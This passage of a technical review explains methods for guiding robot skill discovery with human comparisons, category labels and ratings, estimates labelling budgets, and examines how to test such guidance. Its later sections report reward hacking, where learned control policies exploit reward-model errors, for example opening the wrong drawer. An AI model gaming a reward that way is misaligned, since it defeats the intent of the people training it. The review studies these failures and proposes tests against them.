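There are still good reasons to multiply. A weight can't overwhelm the reward for diversity, because a step still has to go in the direction of its code to earn anything. With addition, if $\alpha$ is very large, the distance reward hardly matters, and every skill may settle on whichever behaviour has the highest predicted score. A weight also changes the reward by the same proportion whether the robot earns 1 or 100 for a step, while an added penalty of 5 would be severe in the first case and trivial in the second.

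The undetermined zero point is more of a problem when the scores are used for multiplying than for adding. If every episode has 75 steps, adding 5 to every learned score gives each path the same bonus, so the robot's choice doesn't change. To turn the scores into weights, someone has to decide which score becomes 0 and which becomes 1. A poor choice can make the guidance useless, since weights of 0.95 for bad states and 1 for good ones would barely affect the robot. Yang and colleagues got poor results when they used CLIP's raw similarity as the weight instead of a weight that was either 1 or a low value.

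An added reward also lets the program change how much it relies on people's answers. In their 2026 method, Hussonnois and colleagues weight the human term by the fraction of planned labels collected so far. The weight rises from 0 to 1, so a model trained on only a few answers has little influence. But the robot learns from the sum of three rewards computed by networks, which is noisy and makes it harder to predict how good a state is. To handle this, they predict a range of possible future rewards for each state instead of a single average.

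### The navigation test

In the navigation test, whose main results appeared earlier, a controller used each repertoire to reach goals in the circular room. It chose a new skill at every step and received a reward only when it reached a goal. For this test, the researchers retrained the skills with random starting positions and averaged the results over nine training runs.

HaSD reached 98.5% of the goals with a hazard cost of 6.7. LSD reached 99.5%, but its hazard cost was 12.0. SMERL trained on comparisons had a hazard cost of only 3.9, but it reached 68.9% of the goals. DIAYN, which the earlier table left out, did worst on both measures, reaching 23.9% of the goals with a hazard cost of 23.9.

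Hussonnois and colleagues summarise these results by ranking the methods on each measure and adding the ranks. HaSD comes second on both measures and gets the best total, 4, while LSD and SMERL with comparisons each get 5. Adding ranks discards the size of the differences. LSD's lead of one percentage point over HaSD counts for one rank, as does HaSD's 23-point lead over the version of SMERL that received the exact reward.

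Compared with LSD, HaSD lowered the hazard cost by 44% and lost about one goal in a hundred, a difference no larger than the spread between its training runs. SMERL with comparisons lowered the cost by another 42% relative to HaSD, but lost three goals in ten. Few owners would accept that loss to keep a robot out of a muddy patch. If the hazard is an open lift shaft, a cost of 3.9 is still far too high, and the team needs something that blocks the robot from entering.

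HaSD's remaining cost may have several causes. An added penalty can always be outweighed, so a robot will cross a hazard if doing so gains enough distance. The reward model may misjudge the edges of a hazard. The controller earned nothing for safety and could change skill at every step, so it may also have combined safe skills into unsafe routes. The test doesn't separate these causes, which have different remedies. A team could raise $\alpha$ to strengthen the penalty, collect more comparisons near the edges to improve the reward model, or give the controller a penalty of its own.

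Preferences can also shape skills for reasons other than safety. In 2023, Hussonnois criticized distance-based methods for finding skills that head in one direction, but never ones that move in circles or zigzags. In 2025, he and his colleagues had the simulated annotator prefer L-shaped paths, and HaSD learned skills that roughly followed them. They had to give the policy and the reward model the robot's last three positions, because you can't tell from a single position whether the robot has just turned a corner. More generally, a reward model can learn a preference about how a movement unfolds only if its inputs cover enough time.

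### Choosing the balance after training

A team rarely knows the right $\alpha$ in advance. Trying several values means training the robot several times, and if people have to answer new questions for each run, the search quickly becomes impractical. Different users may also want different values.

Hussonnois and colleagues therefore built a version called α-HaSD, in which the policy receives $\alpha$ as an input along with the state and the code, $\pi(a \mid s, z, \alpha)$. At the start of each training episode, the program draws $\alpha$ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 and uses that value in the reward, so the policy learns to act differently for each value. After training, a user can raise or lower $\alpha$ without answering more questions.

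In the circular room, the skills avoided the hazards more and covered less ground as $\alpha$ increased. Values between those used in training, such as 0.4, also worked well, but values outside the trained range did not. A user who finds the skills still too reckless at 1 therefore can't simply choose 2, so a team should train with stricter values than it expects to need. Hussonnois and colleagues also warn against making $\alpha$ negative, which rewards the robot for what people dislike and can produce skills contrary to human values.

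Adjusting $\alpha$ is convenient, but it changes only how much weight one set of human comparisons gets. If the people who made the comparisons didn't mind the robot brushing past furniture, a higher $\alpha$ won't make it keep its distance. The owner of a dangerous robot might also want to block the lowest values of $\alpha$, where the comparisons count least.

α-HaSD lets the user set the balance. In his 2023 outline, Hussonnois had planned to let the robot adjust it, using a high-level policy that would raise or lower the reward for diversity according to the situation. His example was crossing a road, where an agent that behaves unpredictably can confuse others and cause an accident. Such a policy would be useful for a robot that moves between an empty warehouse and a crowded corridor, but it would learn from a task reward, which somebody would again have to write.

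### Robots for which discovery itself failed

HaSD depends on the distance reward to produce movement worth guiding. Hussonnois and colleagues tested this in Safety Gymnasium's hazard room with five simulated robots: a point, a car, a racing car, a four-legged robot called Doggo, and an ant. For the point and the racing car, the results resembled those in the circular room. LSD covered a lot of ground but ignored the hazards, while HaSD better balanced covering ground with avoiding hazards.

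With the car, Doggo and the ant, LSD failed to learn relevant skills. The skills it did learn covered little of the room, so the robots rarely entered hazards. The distance reward didn't drive exploration in HaSD either, so training relied mostly on the learned reward, which made HaSD close to ordinary preference learning with a skill code added.

It isn't clear why LSD failed. It had worked on a different simulated ant in 2022, and the new robots trained for five or ten million steps. One known difficulty was that readings from the robots' lidar, a sensor that measures where the hazards are, disrupted LSD's reward and led to skills in which the robots hardly moved. The researchers therefore excluded those readings from $\phi$'s input, so even a method designed to learn from people's answers relied on researchers to choose by hand which readings should count towards diversity.

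Comparisons can partly make up for a weak diversity reward if they favor useful behavior. In another room, the robot could push a box, and the simulated annotator preferred clips in which the box moved far from where it started. With all five robots, HaSD's skills pushed the box over more of the room than LSD's did. As with the arm and the cube, LSD did not specifically reward touching the box. In HaSD, the comparisons rewarded moving the box, and the distance reward varied where it went.

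The test doesn't show how much of this required comparisons, because Hussonnois and colleagues did not try LSD with distance measured by the box's position. Comparisons would have a clearer advantage if people cared how the robot pushed the box, because the box's position alone wouldn't distinguish a gentle push from a violent one.

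## How many human answers a large repertoire needs

People can answer quickly when each question is a still picture. For their 2025 paper, Hussonnois and colleagues made 1,400 comparisons in about an hour, or about 2.6 seconds each. For their 2026 paper, they gave 400 category labels in twelve 90-second sessions, or 2.7 seconds each. (They round the total of 18 minutes up to 20.) Both times, the pictures showed the path of a point through a simple 2D room, and the researchers, who knew the task well, answered the questions themselves.

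Answering would probably take longer for other people and with other robots. A picture of a path shows where the robot went but not how it moved, so a stumble or a violent landing doesn't show up. For legged robots, the 2026 paper suggests short videos instead, and a person usually has to watch most of a video before answering.

In the 2025 study's 2D room experiment, HaSD followed a simulated annotator's preference less closely as the annotator gave fewer comparisons. With only 40 comparisons, it did about as well as the unguided LSD. SMERL's performance fell even more, because it prioritizes the learned reward, which reflected the preference poorly when there were few comparisons.

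Forty comparisons would take a person less than two minutes and, unsurprisingly, achieve little, but 40 answers to a different question can achieve a lot more.

### Labels for kinds of behaviour

A reward model trained on comparisons puts all behaviour on one scale from worse to better. This works if people want one kind of behaviour from a robot, but less well if they want it to run, jump and walk, because a good run is neither better nor worse than a good jump.

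In Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD), the method in the 2026 paper, a person gives a label instead. They watch a clip of 25 steps and either choose a category, such as "running", or mark the clip as irrelevant if it shows no relevant behaviour. Hussonnois and colleagues cite psychology research which found that people sort what they see into everyday categories with little effort or training.

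A network then learns to predict the labels. It gives each step a score $q(c \mid s,a)$ for every category $c$, and the scores over a clip $\sigma$ determine the predicted probability of each label:

$$p(c \mid \sigma) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t q(c \mid s_t,a_t)\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(\sum_t q(c' \mid s_t,a_t)\right)}$$

This is the formula for comparisons, with categories in place of clips. Because the scores add up over a clip, weak evidence at each step can become strong evidence. Suppose there are only two categories, and "running" scores 0.2 higher than the other at every step. The network then gives running a probability of 55% from a single step and 99% from 25 steps.

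To turn the predictions into a reward, SRSD assigns a category to every skill. One part of the skill code is a list of random numbers, and the other part is a switch with one position for each relevant category. If $c_z$ is the category that the switch selects, the reward at each step is

$$r_{\text{rel}} = \log \frac{\exp\left(q(c_z \mid s,a)\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(q(c' \mid s,a)\right)}$$

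The reward is close to 0 when the network gives a probability near 100% that the step belongs to the assigned category. It is −0.11 at a probability of 90%, −0.69 at 50% and −4.61 at 1%. A robot that hops when the switch is set to "run" gets a low reward, even though hopping may be another relevant category. Without this rule, all the skills could end up in whichever category was easiest to learn.

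SRSD adds this reward to two that need no human information, one for reaching unfamiliar states and one for making the skills easy to tell apart. These two encourage the robot to find different ways of running.

The method also chooses which clips to show people. Before each session, the program draws a large batch of stored clips and has the network predict their labels. It discards those predicted to be irrelevant and takes clips from each remaining category, up to the same limit. For the Walker robot, 79% of the clips chosen this way were relevant. The labels were also spread more evenly over the categories than with random sampling. But if the network wrongly labels a useful new behaviour irrelevant, people are unlikely to see the clip and correct the mistake.

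With four categories per robot, SRSD still had some benefit with only 40 labels from the simulated annotator. Its skills scored lower than with 1,400 labels, but higher than those of ComSD, a similar method without human information. This doesn't prove that 40 labels are more useful than 40 comparisons, because the two studies used different robots and measures. The test tasks were also the same as the categories, so the labels gave SRSD information about the test.

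### Why comparisons fall behind

Hussonnois and colleagues prove that labels have an advantage when there are many categories. Let $|\mathcal{C}|$ be the number of categories, including "irrelevant", and let $p$ be the probability that a random clip is irrelevant. A label counts as informative if the clip belongs to any relevant category. The probability of this is $1-p$, regardless of $|\mathcal{C}|$.

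For comparisons, they assume that the program first picks a relevant category, such as running, and then draws two clips at random from everything the robot has done. The comparison is informative if the first clip shows running and the second shows something else. If the relevant categories are equally common, the chance that a clip shows running is

$$a = \frac{1-p}{|\mathcal{C}|-1}$$

and the chance that the comparison is informative is $a(1-a)$. When there are many categories, $1-a$ is close to 1, so the chance falls roughly as $1/|\mathcal{C}|$.

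In the proof, a label is informative if it concerns any relevant category. But a team needs enough labels for each category, and the chance that a random clip shows running is $a$, which also falls as categories are added. The total number of labels therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of categories, and the number of comparisons roughly with the square of that number, because there are more categories to ask about and each question is more likely to be wasted.

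The table shows how many random clips or pairs a team would need, on average, to get 100 informative answers for each category if half of all clips are irrelevant.

| Relevant categories | Chance that a comparison is informative | Labels needed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.8% | 400 | 1,070 |
| 4 | 10.9% | 800 | 3,660 |
| 8 | 5.9% | 1,600 | 13,650 |
| 16 | 3.0% | 3,200 | 52,850 |

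The comparisons do so badly because the program ignores the chosen category when it draws the clips. It could instead use a network's guesses to find one clip of running and one of something else, much as SRSD does when it selects clips to label. The chance of an informative comparison would then depend on the accuracy of the guesses and wouldn't have to fall as $1/|\mathcal{C}|$.

The proof also defines "informative" narrowly. It treats a comparison of two runs as useless, but a person would use that comparison to tell the robot that one way of running is better than another. A category label can't express this preference unless someone has split running into "good running" and "bad running". The proof treats an "irrelevant" label as useless too, although that label teaches the network what the robot should stop doing.

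Hussonnois and colleagues tested the two kinds of answer in a circular 2D room with 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 target sectors, each treated as a category. Both methods got 1,400 simulated answers, or 700 per sector with two sectors and about 88 with sixteen. After training, the researchers sampled 1,000 skills and measured how many ended up in the right sectors and how much of the sectors they covered. HaSD, extended to handle several kinds of preference, began to miss sectors when there were four. SRSD continued to cover them fairly evenly. People would take about the same time to give either kind of answer, so labels also gave better results per hour of human time.

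The difference was smaller on four simulated walking and running robots, each with four categories. SRSD was more likely than HaSD to do well on a random task, but the advantage was statistically clear only after both had trained further on the task's own reward. Either method is reasonable for a handful of categories, but the case for labels is much stronger with sixteen, at least if the alternative is to draw pairs at random.

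### Forty labels on a learned map

COLLIE, the method of Luan and colleagues, needs fewer answers because each question is simpler. The person rates one short clip at a time as good, neutral or bad. Luan and colleagues prefer ratings to comparisons because people often can't tell which of two similar clips is better. Every state in a clip gets the clip's rating, so rating 40 clips of 20 states each provides 800 rated states.

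COLLIE extends these ratings to states that nobody has rated, using the map $\phi$ that METRA learns from the robot's unlabelled practice. The map places consecutive states close together, and consecutive states are usually about equally desirable, so the ratings of a state's neighbours on the map are a reasonable guide to whether people would like it. Similarity in position and joint angles is a worse guide, because a standing robot and a fallen one can have nearly the same position.

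For each state, the program measures the distance on the map to the nearest bad, neutral and good state, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. It then calculates a weight:

$$w(s) = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

If the nearest bad state is 1 unit away, the nearest neutral state 3 units and the nearest good state 5 units, the weight is 0.15. If the neutral state is at 1 unit, the bad at 3 and the good at 5, the weight is 0.90. If the good state is at 1 unit, the neutral at 3 and the bad at 5, it is 1.85. The program multiplies METRA's reward by this weight, so the robot gets the most reward for travelling through places that resemble the good clips.

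No network has to learn from the 40 ratings, which are so few that a network could easily overfit them. The map comes from millions of unlabelled steps. When Luan and colleagues built the map from distances between raw sensor readings instead, the score on Ant North fell from 1,333 to 658.

The experiments tested several numbers of labels on Ant North, where the robot has to stay in a quarter of the plane, and Ant Hole, where it has to avoid four circles. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of safe state coverage (safe cells visited minus unsafe ones) over five training runs.

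| Guidance | Ant North | Ant Hole |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labelled clips | 801 ± 654 | 766 ± 220 |
| 20 labelled clips | 1,036 ± 592 | 830 ± 244 |
| 40 labelled clips | 1,333 ± 129 | 1,149 ± 127 |
| The exact rule | 1,381 ± 150 | 1,296 ± 145 |
| None (METRA) | −1,426 ± 756 | 1,179 ± 147 |

On Ant North, 10 labels were enough to change the average from strongly negative to positive. But with 10 or 20 labels, the results varied so much between runs that a team training one robot could easily get a bad result. Going from 20 to 40 labels raised the average by less than a third but cut the spread by more than three quarters. Those 20 extra labels would take about a minute at the speed Hussonnois and colleagues measured.

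On Ant Hole, COLLIE did not beat METRA even with 40 labels, because METRA made up for its unsafe cells by visiting many more safe ones. But an owner worried about the circles would choose COLLIE, because its safe state ratio was 90.6%, against 74.7% for METRA. Estimates from the averages suggest that COLLIE's skills entered roughly 130 unsafe cells and METRA's about 600.

COLLIE's robot rarely explored the ground directly behind the circles. More labels wouldn't have fixed this, since a version that received the exact rule rarely explored there either. METRA rewards movement in the direction of the skill code, so once the robot has gone round a circle, it gets no reward for turning in behind the circle. Luan and colleagues tried skill codes with four numbers instead of two, but the robot still left these areas unexplored.

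Which clips people label can matter as much as how many. From a batch of 50, COLLIE picks the five clips least like those already labelled. On Ant Hole, labelling 40 clips chosen at random gave a score of 634, lower than the 766 from ten clips chosen by COLLIE's rule, though the runs varied enough that the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the clips where the weight was least certain worked nearly as well as COLLIE's rule on Ant Hole, but on Ant Range, where the robot has to stay inside a circle, it scored −80 against 330. Luan and colleagues think that choosing uncertain clips refines the boundaries already found and neglects the rest of the space.

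They also prove a limit on how often COLLIE misjudges a state. If $P^*$ is the error rate of the best possible classifier, COLLIE's error rate is at most

$$2P^* - \tfrac{3}{2}(P^*)^2$$

That is 18.5% when $P^* = 0.1$. But the proof assumes an unlimited number of labels on independently drawn states. COLLIE uses 40 clips, picks them deliberately and labels 20 neighbouring states at once, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the experiments.

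In the experiments, each rating answered the same question, such as whether the robot was in the north. METRA's skill codes are continuous, so 40 labels guided an unlimited number of skills. The number of answers a team needs therefore depends much more on how many distinctions people want the robot to learn than on how many skills it has. For example, COLLIE's labels would not teach a robot to tell running from hopping.

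### Asking which clips are alike

People can also help decide what counts as a different behaviour. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses search programs that sort solutions into cells by behaviour and keep the best solution found for each cell. Normally, an engineer has to define the cells. In the paper's method, QDHF, a person instead looks at three solutions and judges whether the second or the third is more like the first.

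A network places every solution on a small map, and its training loss for one answer is

$$\max\left(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\right)$$

where $z_2$ is the solution that the person found more similar, $D$ is distance on the map and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5, so training pulls the similar pair together and pushes the other pair apart. Once the second distance reaches 3, the loss is zero.

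In one test, the solutions were positions of a simulated robot arm, and a program judged how similar they were by where the tip of the arm was. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines quality and variety, QDHF scored 72.5. The same search scored 74.8 when it used the true tip positions, and the best method without judgements scored 53.0. QDHF scored only 54.5 when it collected all its judgements at the start, from random solutions. Christiano and colleagues had also found that comparisons collected only at the start were not enough.

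QDHF's score rose with the number of judgements and closely tracked how accurately the map predicted judgements left out of training. Ding and colleagues suggest using this accuracy to decide whether there are enough judgements. A team with 400 judgements could hold back 80, train on growing shares of the other 320, and check whether predictions of the 80 are still improving.

Similarity judgements can take a lot of time to collect, however. In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) ask a person to pick the most similar pair and the most different pair from three clips. They used 25,000 such questions for each simulated robot, and a program answered them in place of a person, according to how much each foot touched the ground. At 2.7 seconds per question, answering them all would take almost 19 hours, and a person would surely need more than 2.7 seconds to compare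 three moving robots.

Even then, the network got both pairs right on new questions 72% of the time for Ant but only 31% for a humanoid. Guessing would give 17%. Performance was poor with too few questions, and Wang and colleagues list the large number of human answers as a limitation of their method.

A robot also can't learn what people want from judgments of similarity alone. If someone correctly says that a robot falling on its back is very different from one falling on its face, a program that rewards variety by this measure will try to learn both.

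### A budget for 1,000 categories

No one has tested any of these methods with 1,000 categories of behaviour, but the measured speeds allow a rough estimate. If each category needs 100 labels and each label takes 2.7 seconds, the total is

$$1{,}000 \times 100 \times 2.7 \text{ s} = 270{,}000 \text{ s} = 75 \text{ hours}$$

That is about two weeks of full-time work. If people watch 10-second videos and answer as soon as each one ends, the work takes 278 hours, or seven weeks. If they need another 2.7 seconds for each answer, the total is 353 hours.

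The figure of 100 comes from the experiment with real labels, which used 400 labels for four categories and produced skills that looked much like those from a simulated annotator. The 400 included clips that the researchers had marked as irrelevant. The table shows how changing this or another assumption affects the estimate.

| Assumption | Labels | Still pictures | 10-second videos |
|---|---|---|---|
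| 10 labels per category are enough | 10,000 | 7.5 hours | 28 hours |
| 100 labels per category, including irrelevant clips | 100,000 | 75 hours | 278 hours |
| 100 relevant labels per category, half of all clips irrelevant | 200,000 | 150 hours | 556 hours |
| 100 labels per category, three people label each clip | 300,000 | 225 hours | 833 hours |
| 100 relevant labels per category, 98% of clips irrelevant | 5,000,000 | 3,750 hours | 13,889 hours |

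The first row matches the smallest number of labels Hussonnois and colleagues tested, 40 for four categories, which helped but gave clearly weaker skills. The last row uses the share of irrelevant clips they found for the one-legged Hopper under random sampling, and shows how much it helps to choose clips well.

The estimate also assumes that choosing among 1,000 categories is as quick as choosing among four. A person can click one of four buttons without thinking, but would have to search a list of 1,000, and five seconds of searching per clip would raise the 75 hours to 214. People would also disagree more often about which label was right, since many of the categories would have to be very similar.

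Another assumption is that the number of labels needed per category stays the same as the repertoire grows. It might fall, because a network that can already recognise 50 kinds of running might need fewer examples to learn another. But finer categories might need more labels, since telling a jog from a slow run takes more examples than telling a run from a jump. The largest test so far had 16 categories, all sectors of a flat room, so there is little evidence either way.

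Even with these doubts, a company could afford the labels if it planned to sell thousands of robots with the same repertoire. A university laboratory that retrains its robot every week could afford them only if it reused old labels or let a model give most of the answers. Most uses would also need far fewer than 1,000 categories. A team that only wants its robot to stay upright and off the stairs might need a few dozen labels for each rule.

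### Categories nobody listed and hazards nobody saw

SRSD fixes the number of relevant categories before training. In the experiment with real labels, people could name new categories as they went along, up to a maximum set in advance. Hussonnois and colleagues leave categories that change during training to future work.

Adding a useful behaviour late takes more work than collecting another 100 labels. Suppose a team has labelled 200,000 clips, half of them as irrelevant, and then decides that crawling is useful after all. Any clips of crawling among the 100,000 labelled irrelevant now have the wrong label, and checking them all using still pictures would take another 75 hours. The robot may also have stopped crawling by then, because the reward has been discouraging it.

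Rare hazards require many more human answers. If one clip in 10,000 shows a dangerous behaviour, people have to see about 30,000 random clips for a 95% chance of finding one example, which takes about 22 hours with still pictures. To collect 100 examples, they would have to see about a million clips, which takes 750 hours. The accuracy test that Ding and colleagues suggest won't show that a network is missing the hazard, because a network that never recognises it still labels about 99.99% of clips correctly.

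The way clips are chosen can make hazards easier or harder to find. COLLIE selects clips unlike those already labelled, so it should find a hazard sooner if the robot's readings are unusual there. It loses this advantage if the robot is treading on a cable that none of its sensors detect, because the readings look like ordinary walking. SRSD might never show anyone a hazard that the network scores as irrelevant, but this is less serious because the robot also gets a low reward for behaviour scored that way. The greater danger is that the network rates a clip as good running while the robot is damaging its knee. People see some of those clips, but they may not notice the damage in a picture or a short video.

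The timing of the answers also matters, because nobody will label a new danger that the robot discovers after the last session. The 2026 locomotion experiments are set to run ten sessions of 140 labels, 20,000 steps apart, so people finish answering after about 200,000 of two million steps. In the 2025 settings for the Safety Gymnasium robots, the last session comes at about 600,000 steps out of five or ten million. These experiments are therefore weaker support for the argument that people should watch the training because new hazards may appear. COLLIE fits that argument better because it spreads its 40 labels over most of the training on Ant, five at a time. A team using comparisons or categories could do the same by saving some of its questions for the later stages.

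### Skills that are harmful only together

A person who labels one clip at a time can approve two skills that are dangerous together. Suppose one skill opens a cellar hatch and another pulls a trolley backwards across the room. Each is useful, so a person would rightly label both as good. But if a controller runs the first and then the second, the robot falls into the cellar.

With 1,000 skills, there are a million ordered pairs, counting a skill followed by itself. A person would need 750 hours to look at one still picture of each pair, or 2,778 hours to watch one 10-second video of each. The billion sequences of three would take 750,000 hours with still pictures, or about 86 years without a break. Asking the question more quickly would not make it possible to check every sequence.

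Longer clips might not be enough to teach the robot about such combinations either. HaSD and SRSD both score each step separately and add up the scores, so the order of the steps doesn't affect the total. If the robot's readings don't include the hatch, the network can't learn that pulling the trolley is safe before the hatch opens and dangerous afterwards. If they do include it, "moving backwards near an open hatch" is a bad state, and a few labels could teach the robot to avoid it. Giving the robot a sensor for what its earlier skills have changed may therefore be a better use of money than labelling more sequences.

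A team can also reduce the number of combinations by grouping skills according to what they change. If 1,000 skills fall into 20 groups, such as those that open things or those that leave objects on the floor, there are only 400 ordered pairs of groups. Watching a 10-second video for each pair would take just over an hour. One video can't represent every pair of skills in two groups, but the videos could show which groups need a closer look.

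The remaining checks should concentrate on the sequences that the robot will run. In the 2025 navigation test, for example, people could have labeled the controller's own routes to help show whether safe skills were being combined into unsafe routes. The simulated annotator in the *Skill Preferences* experiments compared sequences of skills, but nobody used the comparisons to look for dangerous combinations. Such checks go out of date when the controller learns a new task, because it will start to combine the skills in new ways.

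## Testing whether the guidance worked

A team that has used human answers to guide which skills an agent learns can't judge the result by the learned reward, because training has already pushed the skills towards whatever that reward scores highly. The team needs evidence from outside the training loop. Published experiments offer little of it, mainly because a program gave most of the answers in place of a person, and the rule it followed was also used to score the results.

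### Who gave the answers

In the 2D room, Hussonnois and colleagues used the same formula to generate the comparisons and to measure how well the skills matched human preferences. A high score therefore doesn't show that people would approve of the skills.

The Deakin University group's 2025 and 2026 studies each included a test with human answers, which the authors gave themselves. In 2025 they cut paths from earlier runs into segments, paired the segments at random and made 1,400 comparisons. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to answer the new agent's questions during training in their place. The results were similar to those with the formula but noisier, which the authors attribute to errors building up over the two stages.

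This saved time, but nobody watched the new agent. If it had found a new way to cause damage, the stand-in model could only have extrapolated from older paths. The test therefore can't support the argument that people should watch the training to catch new dangers.

In 2026 Hussonnois and colleagues labelled clips themselves while the agent was training. Their labels disagreed with the simulated annotator's 30% of the time, and they suggest two causes. One is randomness, since neither a person nor the simulated annotator always gives a borderline clip the same label. The other, which they consider more important, is that the hand-written reward didn't match their judgement, as with the paths that ended just outside a target area.

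They don't say how much each cause contributed. A team could find out by having the person and the program each label the same clips twice. Disagreement between one labeller's two passes measures randomness. Any disagreement between the person and the program beyond what that randomness explains is a difference in judgement.

The skills learned from the two sets of labels looked alike to the authors, so the 30% did little harm in this room. Accepting a path that ends slightly outside a target is harmless, but being equally lenient about the edge of a stairwell would be harmful.

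Luan and colleagues also tested COLLIE with human labellers, in the task where Ant has to stay inside a circle. Over five training runs with 40 labels each, safe state coverage averaged 361, compared with 362 with the simulated annotator. The labellers looked at drawings of the robot's path and followed a task description that defined the safe area. The result therefore shows that people can apply a clear rule to a drawing, but not whether they recognise a danger that nobody has described to them.

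### How wrong answers affect the skills

Luan and colleagues also tested COLLIE with deliberate labeling errors. They assigned the labels "neutral" and "bad" at random within a band along the border of the hazard. The table shows safe state coverage, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Width of the noisy band | Ant North | Ant Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 1,333 ± 129 | 362 ± 95 |
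| 0.5 | 1,185 ± 125 | 369 ± 52 |
| 1 | 1,084 ± 136 | 361 ± 44 |

Coverage fell by 19% on Ant North and hardly changed on Ant Range, perhaps because of where the robot starts. On Ant North it starts where the two borders meet, so the noise affects the first places it explores, while on Ant Range the border is at least 15 units from the start.

This kind of error is realistic, because people hesitate near a border. It is also mild, since a band one unit wide around the circle has only about a tenth of the circle's area. The test leaves out mistakes far from any border, such as a person missing a flip, and hazards that the labeller doesn't know about.

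It also leaves out consistent mistakes. If a labeller always places the edge of the 20-unit circle two units too far out, the area marked as safe grows by 21%. Further labels from the same person repeat the error, whereas random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate.

Hussonnois and colleagues tried other kinds of error in 2026. SRSD's skills got somewhat worse with 10% of the labels wrong. With more than 50% wrong, they were much worse when used without further training. The skills also got somewhat worse when simulated annotators gave less weight to the beginning or end of a clip. Fine-tuning improved every repertoire, but it relies on a correct reward for the later task.

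Real error rates may be well above 10%. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) used an existing set of crowd-sourced comparisons, in which people's answers agreed with the ranking by the robots' usual reward on 73% of pairs for Half-Cheetah and 64% for a one-legged hopper. Some of the disagreement may reflect what people wanted rather than carelessness.

### When training exploits the reward model's mistakes

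A reward model can score nearly every behaviour correctly and still lead training to a bad result. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 behaviours. Ten are good and should score 1, and the rest are worthless and should score 0. The model scores 99% of them correctly but gives ten of the worthless ones a 2. Training that looks for the highest score will end up with one of those ten worthless behaviours. This is called over-optimisation, and it gets worse as the search gets more thorough.

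Bakshi and Bose measured this in simulated robots that plan their movements. At each step, the planner started from the actions of a policy that imitated recorded behaviour, made 256 random variations of the next 20 actions, and scored each variation with a reward model trained on comparisons. It then acted on a weighted average of the variations. The weights were nearly equal in a gentle search, while a hard search gave almost all the weight to the highest-scoring variations.

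In one test, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and one of the authors compared 300 pairs of clips without seeing their true scores. The author chose correctly in 97.6% of the pairs they could decide, and the reward model predicted held-out answers with 97% accuracy. Yet when the planner searched hard, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the policy the planner started from opened it in all ten of its runs. In a recorded run, the arm made its pulling movement about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

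The 55 pairs that the author couldn't tell apart mattered. When the experimenters put all 300 pairs in their true order, the drawer opened in six of ten runs. With only the easy pairs in their true order, it never opened. The planner had to choose between very similar movements, and the easy pairs contained little information about those. High accuracy on held-out answers didn't reveal the problem, because the held-out pairs were as easy as the rest.

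Hard search didn't always fail, and on the window-opening task it improved the result at every number of labels tested. On the hopper, even a planner with the true reward did worse under hard search, so the reward model wasn't responsible for the whole loss there.

The success rate can also rise while a particular fault becomes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several. Its reward came from Robometer, a general model that scores videos of robots against written instructions. Opening the upper drawer scored nearly as high as opening the middle one, while most other failures scored low.

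The formula for language models rewarded for agreement, extended to any number of outcomes, predicts what training does in this situation. If $p_c$ is the share of attempts with outcome $c$, $r_c$ is their average score and $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for change, the new share is roughly

$$p'_c = \frac{p_c\, e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_{k} p_k\, e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

The table applies this to the initial policy, with $\beta = 0.5$ chosen for illustration, and compares the prediction with what happened.

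| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Predicted share | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

The success rate rose by ten percentage points, which on its own would have looked like an improvement. When Luo and colleagues used the simulator's own measure of success as the reward, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by less than two. On a real robot arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training.

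A team can run a test based on the formula before guided training. The team labels a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, scores them with the reward model and compares the average scores. If attempts with a harmful outcome score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make that outcome more common. Luo and colleagues applied this test in nine studies, seven of them before training, and the prediction was correct each time.

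In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), an agent in a small grid world learned from comparisons that usually favoured a reference policy. The standard training method gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, and the agent stopped exploring alternatives. The equivalent fault in a repertoire would be a loss of variety, so a team should also compare coverage before and after guidance. *FLoRA* (2025) warns that fitting a reward model too closely to one part of the state space can make the policy worse.

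### Whether diversity makes this worse

Skill discovery rewards an agent for going to new places, and a reward model is likely to be least reliable in places unlike its training clips. A search for diverse behaviour may therefore reach the model's worst mistakes more often than training on a single task does. The studies by Hussonnois, Luan and their colleagues don't test this inference, and the planning experiments involve no diversity reward.

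The planning results partly support it. In every task where hard search did damage, except Half-Cheetah, the reward model ranked plans less accurately in states the search reached than in states the original policy visited. But in the window task, most states lay outside the labelled data even without search, and search still helped. Unfamiliar states alone are evidently not enough to cause a failure.

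Bakshi and Bose also tried a planner that got a bonus wherever five reward models disagreed, which is the closest of their tests to rewarding novelty. It failed in all ten runs of a task in which the arm slides a plate, but it also failed without the bonus, so the bonus didn't cause the failure.

Diversity could also help, because varied behaviour gives people more varied clips to judge, but only until the last feedback session. In the 2025 settings for the 2D room, the last of ten sessions comes at about 138,000 of a million steps, and the agent keeps exploring for the remaining 86% of training. A direct test would train one agent with the diversity reward and one without it, both using the same fixed reward model, then ask people to judge the highest-scoring behaviour of each.

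In the planning experiments, the best remedy was to label the planner's own attempts. With 500 simulated labels from the original data, hard search opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs. When half of the 500 labels came from the planner's own attempts, it succeeded in 8 of 10 runs. The equivalent for skill discovery is to ask the last questions about the skills with the highest learned scores.

### Hazards met before the first question

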